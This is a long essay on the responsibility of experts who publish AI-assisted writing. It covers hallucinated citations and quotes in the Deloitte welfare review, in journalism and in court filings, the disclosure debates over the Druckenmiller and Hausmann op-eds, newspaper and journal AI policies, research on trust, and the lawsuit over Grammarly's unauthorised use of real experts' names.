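In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 review of the system Australia uses to enforce conditions on welfare payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the review, released emails listing errors in its citations. The review credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote. It cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title to support a point about software design, but the article argues against imposing excessive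 conditions on welfare. It also attributed two quoted sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order by "Justice Davis". The judge's name is Davies, and the order has no such paragraphs, according to the department's correspondence.

Three days before delivery, the department's staff had sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems with the footnotes and page numbers, all of them broken links or formatting faults. A welfare academic spotted the invented sources and told the *Australian Financial Review*, which contacted Deloitte seven weeks after the report's date.

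Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released. At the end of the project, its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and fixed some mistakes but missed others.

Deloitte returned about A$98,000, and the partner responsible is leaving, according to HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. The firm insists the errors didn't affect its findings. It may be right, but the department had paid for advice "underpinned by clear evidence", and some of that evidence didn't exist. A review under Deloitte's chief risk officer produced a corrected version in September 2025, and the department replaced that with another corrected version in February 2026.

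Here the report appeared under a firm's name, and the released letters have the partners' names blacked out, so readers couldn't tell which individual had vouched for it. The names they could see belonged to people like Crawford and Carney, who had no part in the report and had to deny or correct what it attributed to them.

### Quotations nobody spoke

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, wrote about journalism as a fellow at Mediahuis, the paper's owner. He used ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool to summarise long reports, and took quotations from the summaries. In March 2026 *NRC* alleged that he had published dozens of false quotations. Seven people told the paper they had never said what he attributed to them. One of the people he misquoted describes the experience in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026).

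Euronews (2026) reports that Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, who told readers he had made exactly the mistake he often warned colleagues about. He had known about the problem since the previous year, when it turned up in two of his articles. Stephens (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended over AI-generated quotes*, adds that he also admitted it was a mistake not to correct the false quotations at once. That seems the more serious failure, because he decided to leave the errors uncorrected, whereas a model's output had misled him about what people said.

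In a similar case, Benj Edwards lost his job at Ars Technica in early 2026. He had tried to extract an engineer's statements from a website with Claude, but the site blocked it. He then tried ChatGPT, which made the statements up. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* quotes his public statement that it was all his fault.

### Where the errors got in

In these cases the model was filling in references, shortening a summary or pulling out quotations rather than inventing an argument, and people tend to be less careful with such clerical jobs. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a lawyer who asked Microsoft's Copilot only to improve the writing in a brief and never expected it to add citations, but it added invented ones. An expert who checks her draft only before a model polishes it will miss any errors the model adds.

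The people who found the errors mostly had a special reason to look. Hancock's critics were opposing lawyers, and Deloitte's critics knew the small field whose literature it had cited. No opposing lawyer checks a newspaper column, so false claims there probably last longer.

Most of the known cases also involve invented references, which anyone can catch by searching for the cited book. It takes a local hydrologist to spot a false claim about recent building behind a particular levee. Plausible errors of that sort could be far more common than invented references, and much less likely to make the news.

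### When somebody else ran the model

Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, gave written testimony in a copyright case that music publishers had brought against the company. She proposed a margin of error for a sample of chatbot conversations and cited a statistics article in support. In the sworn *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025), one of Anthropic's outside lawyers describes asking Claude to format the reference. Claude gave the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. Chen and the legal team opened the real article, which supported her point. The team corrected the page numbers, but nobody noticed the wrong title.

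The judge struck the paragraph and found that the error weakened the credibility of the whole declaration (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic’s Olivia Chen’s declaration*, 2025). Chen therefore lost credibility over a mistake someone else introduced into a reference to an article she had read.

A case in Tacoma, *LeDoux v. Outliers*, ended much worse. A nurse said the Army had court-martialled her after she took tainted supplements. Her lawyer filed papers with dozens of false citations, and some of the expert reports contained them too. In February 2026 the lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). She later conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that two AI tools had generated the citations. The experts apparently hadn't checked the citations.

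The court fined the lawyer $3,000. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that in August the court excluded an expert because of the false citations, found that the nurse had too little evidence without him, and permanently dismissed her case. She lost the most, although she had neither run the model nor signed the report.

The named expert should always have the duty to correct the text, because readers trusted her name and she is competent to say what it ought to have said. Whether she is also at fault for the errors depends more on what she could reasonably have caught. Chen had read her source and overlooked a wrong label, while the expert in Tacoma apparently signed a report without looking up its references. An expert who lets a press officer run the model and doesn't read the draft is at fault too, because she chose that arrangement.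 If somebody changes the text after an expert has approved it, she still needs to correct it but has little to apologise for.

### Less credit, full blame

In 2023 Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that people who produce work with a model remain open to blame if the result is bad but don't deserve matching praise if it is good, according to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025). *What Makes Creation Human?* describes this as losing on both sides, because the public tends to give the system some of the credit for the good parts.

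This seems right as a moral argument, and it isn't really unfair. People earn credit for what they contributed and blame for what they could have prevented. Ruth Amsel, the invented hydrologist, didn't think of the claim that a higher levee encourages building, so she would deserve little credit if it were true of her town. But it is false there, and she deserves blame because she could have looked up the building permits. The gap between credit and blame shrinks as the expert supplies more. If she had dictated the whole argument, she would have earned most of the credit for it.

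Whether people judge this way is less certain. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), which studies how mock jurors reassign fault when they can no longer assign any to an AI, cites experiments with mixed results. In one, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred. In another, they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. In a third, participants read about publicised AI failures, and a moral violation made them judge the AI's conduct more wrong, but not its users' conduct. But driving is very different from writing a signed column, and in the court cases nobody seriously proposed blaming GPT-4o or Claude.

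The asymmetry gives an expert a good reason to check a draft, but also a reason to keep quiet about using the model, since she gets full credit as long as nobody knows.

### What a signature requires

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, drafted the paper or critically revised it, approved the final version, and accepted accountability for all of it. The committee doesn't let journals list a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot can't be accountable. An expert can meet these conditions with a draft that a model wrote, but must critically revise the draft, not just approve it.

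Signing a document carries more responsibility in American courts. Experts make their declarations under penalty of perjury, and federal rules require their testimony to be reliable. Lawyers also have a duty to check what they file, and they can't delegate it. Provinzino suggested that this duty may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output. Another judge's order, quoted by Crowell & Moring, holds whoever signs a filing fully responsible for its content, even if AI drafted all of it.

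Experts may still use models. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) compares two experts who had a chatbot check their findings. One had written his report from decades of experience before using it, and the court let him testify. The other couldn't remember his prompts or explain the chatbot's sources, and the court rejected his valuation, partly for other reasons. Courts also don't always exclude an expert over bad references. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a case in which a report with mistaken citations survived a challenge.

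Op-ed writers do not swear an oath, and a newspaper can do little more than print a correction, remove the piece or stop publishing the author. Press Gazette reports that the *Sydney Morning Herald* removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI in writing it.

### Checking a draft before signing

Reading a draft attentively is not enough. In a Kansas case, one lawyer read his colleagues' filings in full on the day they were due. None of the quotations or citations struck him as odd, so he didn't check them, according to a 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026). Invented references look like real ones, so an expert has to go through the claims whether or not they seem suspicious:

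1. **Finish all the model's edits first.** If a model touches the text again, even for commas or length, compare the two versions and check every change.
2. **List the claims.** Include each fact, figure, quotation and reference, and each reason offered for the conclusion.
3. **Mark where each claim came from.** Compare the list with the notes or dictation. Anything that isn't in them came from the model and needs the most attention.
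4. **Open every source.** Check the title and authors against the document itself, then find the passage and make sure it supports the claim. Carney's article was real, but Deloitte had cited it for something else.
5. **Find quotations in the original.** A model's summary doesn't count. If there is no recording or document, ask the person.
6. **Test general claims against the case at hand.** A claim that is true elsewhere may be false here.
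7. **Cut whatever remains unconfirmed, and keep the list.** It will help if somebody later asks for a correction.

An 800-word column might contain 25 such claims. At five minutes each, checking them would take about two hours, which could easily be more time than the model saved. Experts can hand part of the work to another model, but Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that models, though improving at checking legal citations, still make too many mistakes for such high stakes. The models also can't open many of the sources.

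Checking each claim also can't reveal what a draft leaves out. Even if every reference in the glyphosate review had been genuine and accurate, a reader who looked them all up would not have learned which other cancer studies it omitted. Whoever signs the draft has to know the field well enough to notice what is missing.

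## Must readers be told that a model wrote it?

An expert who checks a draft claim by claim knows which parts came from the model, but her readers don't unless she tells them. Disclosure means telling readers that a model took part in the writing, and how. In August 2026 two financial newspapers took opposite views of when readers need it. The *Wall Street Journal* published no notice with an op-ed that AI had helped to draft, while the *Financial Times* put one above a column that AI had shortened.

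### The investor

The *Journal* published Stanley Druckenmiller's "Let the Bond Market Speak" on Monday, 24 August. In it he criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening in the bond market to hold down the government's long-term borrowing costs. Druckenmiller argued that only high borrowing costs might still make American politicians deal with the debt, so suppressing them rewards delay. The byline was itself news because the two men had worked together under the investor George Soros, and people sometimes call Druckenmiller Bessent's mentor, according to Stein (2026), in *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*.

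Readers soon noticed the prose, and some posted scans from the AI-writing detector Pangram. Not all of them minded. The former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm called it "the sickest burn of 2026" that Druckenmiller hadn't even spent his own time explaining why Bessent was wrong (quoted in Peck, 2026, *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*).

Druckenmiller told Stein that "of course" he had used AI, "for the same reason I use a calculator when I do math problems". But he denied that a machine had written the whole column (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Druckenmiller says he used AI to write WSJ op-ed criticizing Bessent*). He also didn't see why his use of AI was relevant (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*).

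In Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop*, Susie Banikarim objected to the calculator comparison because a calculator performs a single task and can't build a financial model or decide what to assume. The comparison is not so bad if Druckenmiller supplied the argument and the AI only worded it, but it fails if the AI also supplied some of the reasons. He said he had rejected many of its suggestions, which implies that he accepted others, and readers can't tell which.

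Paul Gigot, the *Journal*'s editorial page editor, defended Druckenmiller's op-ed in a statement that Nover (2026) quotes in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*. Gigot said an outside contribution should reflect "an author's original argument", and the author should have "the standing and credibility to make it". In his view, Druckenmiller met both standards because the paper knew him well and the op-ed was beyond doubt his "genuine opinion".

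Those are sensible tests, but a genuine opinion isn't the same as an original argument. An editor who has known Druckenmiller for years can be confident that he holds the opinion, but would have to ask him whether he worked out the reasons himself. The difference may not matter much for this op-ed, because its main news was that Bessent's mentor had turned against his policy, but it would matter a great deal for a professor's column about a drug or a levee.

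The *Journal* printed no notice with the op-ed and, Nover reports, added none after Druckenmiller's admission. Its newsroom has separate standards, which require a journalist to review any work with AI input before it appears. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some newsroom staff and the paper's union raised concerns about the precedent. Gigot dismissed his critics as "media hall monitors". He also wrote in a follow-up column, Abu-Fadel reports, that it "wouldn't be honest" to claim that contributors never use AI. That is a fair point, but it seems a better argument for telling readers about AI use than for leaving them to guess.

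Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, then asked the opinion editors of 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would do the same. None of those who replied said they would. Chris Jones of the *Chicago Tribune* answered, "We are looking for human opinions, crafted and honed by humans." Editors who agreed with Gigot had little reason to reply during a public row, so the survey may overstate how united opinion editors are.

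### The professor

Earlier that month, the *Financial Times* had published a column on the Trump administration's tariffs by Ricardo Hausmann, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School. After readers questioned the prose, the paper added a note at the top explaining that "AI was used to condense a longer draft of this column" before Hausmann submitted it, and that the paper's code prohibits AI in the writing process.

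Hausmann had broken the rule, but the evidence that the argument was his is unusually good. Drezner (2026), in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*, points out that the column built on work Hausmann has done for more than twenty years. When he began that work, no chatbot existed to give him the central idea. The shorter version could still have lost qualifications he would have wanted to keep, and only comparing the two drafts would show whether it did.

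Many critics treated the column as if AI had written all of it. One social media post quoted by the *New York Post* called it some of the worst "AI slop" in a major publication. Michael Socolow, a media historian at the University of Maine, complained that the column would make it harder to get students to write in their own style. Ren LaForme of Poynter, a journalism institute, asked instead how different this was from using AI to cut 200 words from a draft.

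Drezner, himself an academic dean, points out that Hausmann, a professor, met more scorn than Druckenmiller, an investor who had apparently used AI for more of the writing. Part of the reason is that Hausmann broke a rule of the paper that published him and Druckenmiller didn't. But people also seem to expect different things of the two men, because a professor's job is to reason in public and teach others to do so, and Druckenmiller was never admired for his prose.

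### Why tell readers about a model but not a ghostwriter?

The most common argument against requiring disclosure is that newspapers have long printed op-eds written by aides or public relations firms without telling readers. If that is acceptable and a model does the same job, readers don't need to be told about the model either. Joe Weisenthal, who hosts a Bloomberg podcast, made this case after the Druckenmiller op-ed. He thinks the only question that will last is whether the writing is good.

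Helen Jung of the *Oregonian* told Nieman Lab it would be hard to justify forbidding ordinary contributors to polish their own writing with AI when her paper, like others, gets op-eds that communications staff wrote or heavily edited for executives and officials. She would still not let AI generate the argument or the draft.

Parity requires only that newspapers treat a person's help and a machine's alike, whether by disclosing both or banning both. Tofel, who writes a newsletter about journalism, starts from disclosing both in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing* (2026). He sees no sense in a rule that lets a writer conceal a person's help but not a machine's. He suggests bylines such as "By Susie Smith and Claude", with the order reversed if the model did most of the work. He would require disclosure for substantive editing but not for copy editing. Condensing would require it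 only if it changed the substance, so under Tofel's rules Hausmann might not have had to tell readers anything.

Tofel makes an exception for op-eds. He argues that readers probably understand that presidents and chief executives don't write their own, so disclosure matters less there. Instead, he thinks editors should know who or what wrote the piece and make sure that the person signing it stands behind every word.

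Kennedy quotes that exception and leans the other way. He would require a notice on a chief executive's op-ed whether a person or a model ghostwrote it. He expects the notice to weaken the argument in readers' eyes, and thinks it should, if the executive couldn't be bothered to write. (He makes an exception of his own for speeches, because the speaker at least has to deliver them.)

A stricter reply is that neither kind of ghostwriting is acceptable. Ernest Bormann's old charge that ghostwritten speeches deceive the audience would rule out both. The investor Jason Calacanis came close to this view after the Druckenmiller op-ed. He called it "unforgivable" not to disclose AI in the first sentence, and added that an opinion isn't worth publishing if its author can't take the time to write it. That standard seems too harsh on a surgeon who can dictate a careful argument but has no time to turn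 it into prose.

The last reply is that models and human ghostwriters differ in ways that matter to readers, but the difference depends heavily on the case. A human ghostwriter normally has to talk to the client, while a model can work from a one-line prompt. Yet the nuclear industry's ghostwriter sent Sheldon Landsberger finished columns, while Adrienne Adams's team in New York had a model work from her own public comments and interviews. Readers learned more about Adams's thinking from the model's text than about Landsberger's from the ghostwriter's columns.

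Readers therefore most need to know how much of the argument the expert supplied, whoever typed it. On that view, Kennedy's rule is better than Tofel's exception for anyone published as an expert. Readers may well assume a president has help, but the reaction to Hausmann suggests they don't assume it of a professor. Naming the model would also help readers notice when experts who agree have relied on the same one.

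### Current rules

Most of the newspapers that have described their rules ban AI-written text instead of requiring a notice. The *New York Times* is the strictest of these and bans using generative AI even to clean up prose. It also told freelancers, in an email quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, not to submit anything "that has been input into these tools". Taken literally, this means a freelancer who asks a chatbot to criticise a finished draft can no longer submit it.

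Scholarly publishing mostly allows AI and asks authors to report it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors wants authors to disclose AI use to the journal at submission and describe it in the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, asks authors to state which tool they used and how. Publishers including the Association for Computing Machinery and Springer Nature have adopted similar rules (Fang, Wen and Lee, *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, 2026).

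| Who sets the rule | What an author may do with AI | What the author or publisher must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* opinion pages | Use it in writing, if the argument is the author's own | Nothing |
| *New York Times* | No generative AI in drafting or editing | No provision, because the use is banned |
| *Washington Post* | Nothing: guests confirm that they used no AI or "editing software" | No provision, because the use is banned |
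| *Financial Times* | No use in the writing process | No standing rule, though it added a note to Hausmann's column |
| *Los Angeles Times* | Research and reporting, but no generated text | None reported |
| *USA Today* | Basic spelling and grammar checks | None reported |
| Medical journal editors' committee | Use it, with a human author accountable | The use, to the journal and in the paper |
| Committee on Publication Ethics | Use it, with a human author accountable | The tool and how the author used it |
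| Springer Nature | Use it, with a human author accountable | The use, in the methods section, except for copy editing |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | No limit on use | That AI generated the text, unless the exemption for reviewed text applies |

The bans don't work very well. In Albergotti's count of guest columns in August 2026, Pangram found AI text in 50 columns at three papers. Of these, 29 appeared in papers that forbade it, 12 in the *Times* and 17 in the *Post*. One was a *Times* essay by Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency and didn't respond to Albergotti. The *Post* had asked its guests to confirm that they had used neither AI nor editing software. Since that wording would rule out a spellchecker, contributors may not have taken it literally.

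Rules that require disclosure have produced little of it. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2025) found that only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use. American newspapers rarely disclose it either, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*.

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose when it has generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. A broad exemption covers text that has gone through human review or editorial control, provided a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

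Almost any newspaper op-ed meets those conditions. If Druckenmiller's had appeared in a European paper, an editor would have reviewed it and the publisher would have been responsible for it, so the paper would not have had to tell readers about the AI. An expert who reviews her own newsletter and takes responsibility for it could probably claim the exemption too. The disclosure rule is mainly useful against websites that publish machine-written text without anyone taking responsibility for it.

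The exemption also depends on what counts as review. An editor who fixes the headline and one who checks every source could both say they reviewed the text. The European Commission has tried to make this more concrete in a voluntary code of practice. Under its first draft, from December 2025, publishers who rely on the exemption would keep records of the review and of who was responsible.

American state laws have concentrated on media other than text. California's 2024 AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. In early 2026, New York legislators proposed a FAIR News Act that would require news organisations to label material that AI substantially wrote. Unlike the European article, it would not let a publisher avoid the label just by having an editor review the text.

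### When do people think disclosure is necessary?

Fang and colleagues cite a survey by Trusting News in which 93.8 percent of more than 6,000 news readers said they wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. Answering yes required nothing of readers, and the question didn't distinguish between using AI to correct a comma and using it to generate a column.

In August 2025, Fang and colleagues gave each of 727 American adults one short scenario in which somebody wrote with AI, and asked whether disclosure was necessary. Some participants imagined being the writer and others the reader, and the scenarios varied in how the writer had used the AI. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds that a participant would say yes, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

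| Change in the scenario | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| The writer steered the AI towards a definite plan, instead of letting it lead | × 0.29 | × 1.36 |
| The AI's text went in almost unedited, instead of serving as a reference | × 2.6 | × 2.3 |
| The writer could have produced something comparable alone | × 0.47 | × 0.73 |
| The writer put in a lot of effort | × 0.95 | × 0.79 |

Readers cared a good deal about who was in charge but hardly at all about effort, and the differences for effort could easily be chance. An expert who spends an afternoon refining prompts therefore shouldn't expect readers to excuse her from disclosure. Readers and writers clearly differed only in the first row. If the writer had a plan, readers were less inclined to require disclosure, but writers were, if anything, more inclined to.

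Fang and colleagues report that, in scenarios where the AI led, writers had 80 percent lower odds than readers of finding disclosure necessary. Adding the study's coefficients for a writer who steered the AI, with everything else unchanged, shrinks that gap to about 5 percent. So writers disagreed with readers most when they had given the AI the least direction, which is also when readers would most want to be told.

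Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may give themselves too much credit for a good result, or may have stopped noticing AI because it is built into so many writing tools. Participants only imagined these situations, which included cover letters, tutorials and stories but no op-eds. But the purpose of the text made no clear difference, so the pattern may well apply to op-eds too.

### What happens when writers disclose

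*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. The experiments covered professors, analysts, managers and investment funds, among others. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who said nothing. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought it accurate, but it didn't disappear. It also persisted when the researchers changed the wording of the disclosure or made it compulsory.

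Schilke and Reimann explain this in terms of legitimacy. People expect someone in a given role to work in a certain way, and they learn from the disclosure that the person didn't. The scorn for Hausmann fits this explanation. The explanation also implies that the penalty should shrink if using AI becomes an accepted part of a professor's work, though nobody knows how quickly that might happen.

Readers can lose trust in an author and still be persuaded by the text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some arguments were labeled as written by an AI, some as written by a human policy expert, and some had no label. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

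This counts against Kennedy's expectation that disclosure would weaken an executive's argument. The implications for a named expert are less clear. Participants could judge those short arguments on their merits, but a reader who can't check a cardiologist's claims about statins has to rely on her reputation. If disclosure damages her reputation, her column may lose more of its persuasiveness than an unsigned argument would. None of these experiments used a columnist whom readers already knew.

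The best evidence on wording comes from news headlines. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate and want to share them less, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Labelling a headline false had about three times as large an effect.

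Altay and Gilardi traced the distrust to an assumption that AI had written the whole headline without supervision. A vague label can therefore make readers underestimate the expert's part, just as silence can make them overestimate it. A reader who sees "AI-generated" above a column that an expert dictated may conclude that she contributed nothing. Clearer wording can prevent that mistake, though Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that the author would still lose some trust.

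### Why writers keep quiet

An expert deciding whether to disclose has an obvious reason not to, since disclosure costs trust for certain and silence costs something only if somebody finds out. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by somebody else does more damage than admitting it. Let $D$ be the loss from disclosing, $E$ the larger loss from exposure and $q$ the chance of exposure. Thinking only of her reputation, she does better to keep quiet whenever:

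$$q<\frac{D}{E}$$

Suppose an expert would lose 10 points of readers' trust by disclosing that a model wrote her column, and 25 if she hid it and was exposed. She would then lose less trust on average by staying silent, as long as the chance of exposure was below 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but the real chance is probably far below 40 percent for an ordinary expert in a regional paper. But a famous investor attacking the Treasury secretary should expect somebody to scan his column for AI writing within hours.

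A ban gives contributors more to lose by disclosing that they used AI. A contributor who tells the *New York Times* that a model cleaned up her essay can expect it to be rejected, so $D$ includes the loss of the whole publication. Unless the newspaper also makes exposure more likely, the ban gives dishonest contributors an advantage over honest ones. The *Journal*'s policy removes the risk of rejection, but it gives contributors no reason to volunteer a notice that might make readers trust them less. Under either policy, readers usually learn that AI was used only when outsiders suspect it.

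Confusion, as well as fear of judgment, keeps writers from disclosing AI use. Fang and colleagues cite research showing that many policies don't explain how to disclose, and that many writers don't know when readers expect it. A publication can easily fix this by giving contributors a template and a few examples. It can also penalise writers who don't disclose. The blogging platform Medium limits the distribution and earnings of undisclosed AI-generated writing, although this works only if Medium can recognise the text.

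Newspapers could ask every contributor who drafted the text, from what material, and who checked it. An editor would then have the answers on file even if the paper printed only some of them. A contributor could lie, but lying in reply to a direct question is harder to excuse than leaving something out. Asking about human ghostwriters too would also address Jung's worry about fairness, because a chief executive's press office would have to answer the same questions.

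Writers who don't use AI can say so instead. Kennedy's blog, for example, carries the label "100% handcrafted". If most of these writers did this, readers could become suspicious of those who said nothing about it. But anyone can copy the label, and the flagged columns at the *Post* suggest that a written assurance doesn't prevent AI use.

### Three ways to word it

Suppose Ruth Amsel, the invented hydrologist, dictates a column for buying out the houses behind the levee. A model turns her dictation into prose and adds a comparison of repair costs, which she checks. She could disclose this in at least three ways:

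1. "The author used AI in preparing this column."
2. "Claude drafted this column from the author's notes. She edited and approved it."
3. "I dictated the argument and my reasons for it. Claude turned them into prose and added the comparison of repair costs in the fourth paragraph, which I checked against the town's accounts. Please send corrections to me."

All three could be true of the same column. Readers can infer almost nothing from the first, because it covers everything from corrected commas to a column written from a one-line request. Those who assume the worst, as people did with the headlines, would underestimate Amsel's part in the column and trust her somewhat less.

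The second lets readers infer that the wording is mostly the model's and that Amsel accepts the result. It doesn't tell them whether her notes contained a full argument or just a topic and a conclusion. "Edited and approved" can also suggest more editing than took place, since people often approve a model's text after changing very little.

A reader can infer from the third that Amsel holds the view and did most of the reasoning, and see which point came from elsewhere. Naming the accounts lets a sceptical reader repeat her check, and the last sentence makes her answerable for mistakes. She should write it on the day she finishes the column, while she still has the dictation to compare with the draft. A few weeks later, she may remember the model's point as her own.

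## May an expert's voice be used without consent?

With a notice about AI use, readers can learn what the expert contributed to a text. In August 2025, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly began selling advice under the names of experts who had contributed nothing and didn't know their names were being used.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

Angwin (2026) filed a complaint about the feature, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc*, which describes how it worked for subscribers paying $12 a month. When a user submitted a draft, Grammarly announced that it was "finding experts to review your piece" and then that it was "applying ideas from" particular people. Comments appeared beside the text, each with an expert's name. Those from "Julia Angwin", an investigative journalist, included "Sharpen the opening". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert, and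 a button inserted sample wording into the draft.

The experts included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the psychologist Steven Pinker, along with lesser-known academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). Some were dead, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the historian David Abulafia, who had died that January, according to Literary Hub's *Grammarly pulled its weird AI feature impersonating writers without permission*.

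The support page promised insights "from leading professionals, authors, and subject-matter experts". Newton, a technology journalist who was on the list himself, points out in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* that a disclaimer a few hundred words further down said the names did not indicate any affiliation or endorsement. He tried the feature on a colleague's report about a protest. It used the name of John Carreyrou, who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, to suggest opening with sensory details such as "chalk dust in the air". An investigative reporter would presumably check first that such details were true.

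Other advice contradicted the people it named. PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* (2026) quotes Stevie Bonifield of The Verge, who got a suggestion "inspired by" the editor Sean Hollister to add context that was already in the article. Hollister, who had edited Bonifield, prefers to avoid repetition. Published articles don't show what an editor cut or asked for, so even a model trained on all of them has little information about how the person edits. Another comment cited William Strunk, among others, for advice to replace repetition with "vivid, varied sentence patterns", but in *The Elements of Style* Strunk criticises writers who think they should constantly vary the form of their expressions.

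Wired reported on the feature on 4 March 2026. Within a week the company offered to let experts opt out by email, but they had no reliable way to find out whether they were on the list. Users couldn't choose an expert. The Verge had found Kaitlyn Tiffany of *The Atlantic* on the list, but when she pasted in article after article, the feature never offered her as an expert. Ryan (2026), in *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants*, objected that opting out made the people being harmed responsible for stopping it.

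On 11 March Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, announced that it was disabling the feature, and Angwin sued the same day. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised. He also told Times Higher Education that very few people had used the feature and that the legal claims were without merit.

Mehrotra later defended the use of names as attribution in an interview with The Verge's editor, Nilay Patel, excerpted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Natural Writer* (2026). He argued that people who publish online hope to be credited, which requires using their names. But attribution tells readers where something came from, and "Sharpen the opening" came from a model. His argument would be a good defence of a tool that quoted Angwin's books and linked to them. Patel, who was also on the list, raised this difference, but Mehrotra declined to concede it.

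Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent, which she estimates is at least hundreds of people. She is suing under the publicity laws of New York and California, and alternatively claims that Superhuman unjustly enriched itself. In June 2026 Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed the filing and the judge, John Koeltl, but no ruling.

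If she wins, the value of the names will be hard to determine. She alleges that Superhuman earned millions of dollars from subscriptions that included Expert Review, but those subscriptions also included a plagiarism checker and many other tools.

### What each law protects

Angwin did not sue for copyright infringement, false endorsement or defamation. To see why, suppose three people imitate Ruth Amsel, the invented hydrologist who wants her town to buy out the houses behind its levee. A property developer's website publishes "Why the Levee Is Enough, by Ruth Amsel", which she has never seen. A blogger posts "What Ruth Amsel might say about our levee", with a note at the top saying that a model wrote it and she had no part in it. A consultant sells a newsletter about floods under his own name, using a model to imitate her short sentences and dry asides.

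**Copyright** protects the words she wrote, but not her style, her facts or her opinions. The closest precedent involves spoken voices. Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, ruled on a suit by two voice actors against a company that sold AI clones of their voices. Copyright protects the original recordings, the judge held, but not the abstract qualities of a voice or new recordings that imitate it, as Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains. Protection for text is somewhat broader because a close paraphrase can infringe too. Copyright is therefore most useful against clumsy imitations, like the product reviews in which Gemini 3 Pro repeated whole sentences from its samples. A model that has learned Amsel's habits without repeating her sentences is probably safe. (Whether a developer may train on her columns in the first place is a separate dispute.)

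**The right of publicity** covers the commercial use of a person's identity. New York forbids using a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade without written consent. "Voice" here means the sound of someone speaking. California has a similar statute, and an older judge-made rule there protects "identity" more generally. Angwin wrote in the *New York Times* that at least 25 states have publicity statutes (quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*). She complained that these laws form a patchwork, since some cover only advertising and others only celebrities (quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly*, 2026).

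This law suits her case because it applies even if no one was fooled. Grammarly's disclaimer might help against a charge of misleading customers, but a disclaimer doesn't change whether a company used someone's name to sell a product without consent. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?* (2026) describes the issue as what happens when a real person's identity becomes part of what a company sells.

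Superhuman's best defense may be that it used the names to inform people. Publicity law makes exceptions for news and commentary. In *Finger v. Omni*, a New York case that Angwin's own complaint cites, a family lost for that reason after a magazine illustrated an article on fertility with their photograph. But in 1967 New York's highest court ruled for the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn against a biography full of invented dialogue. A column invented in Amsel's name looks more like Spahn's case.

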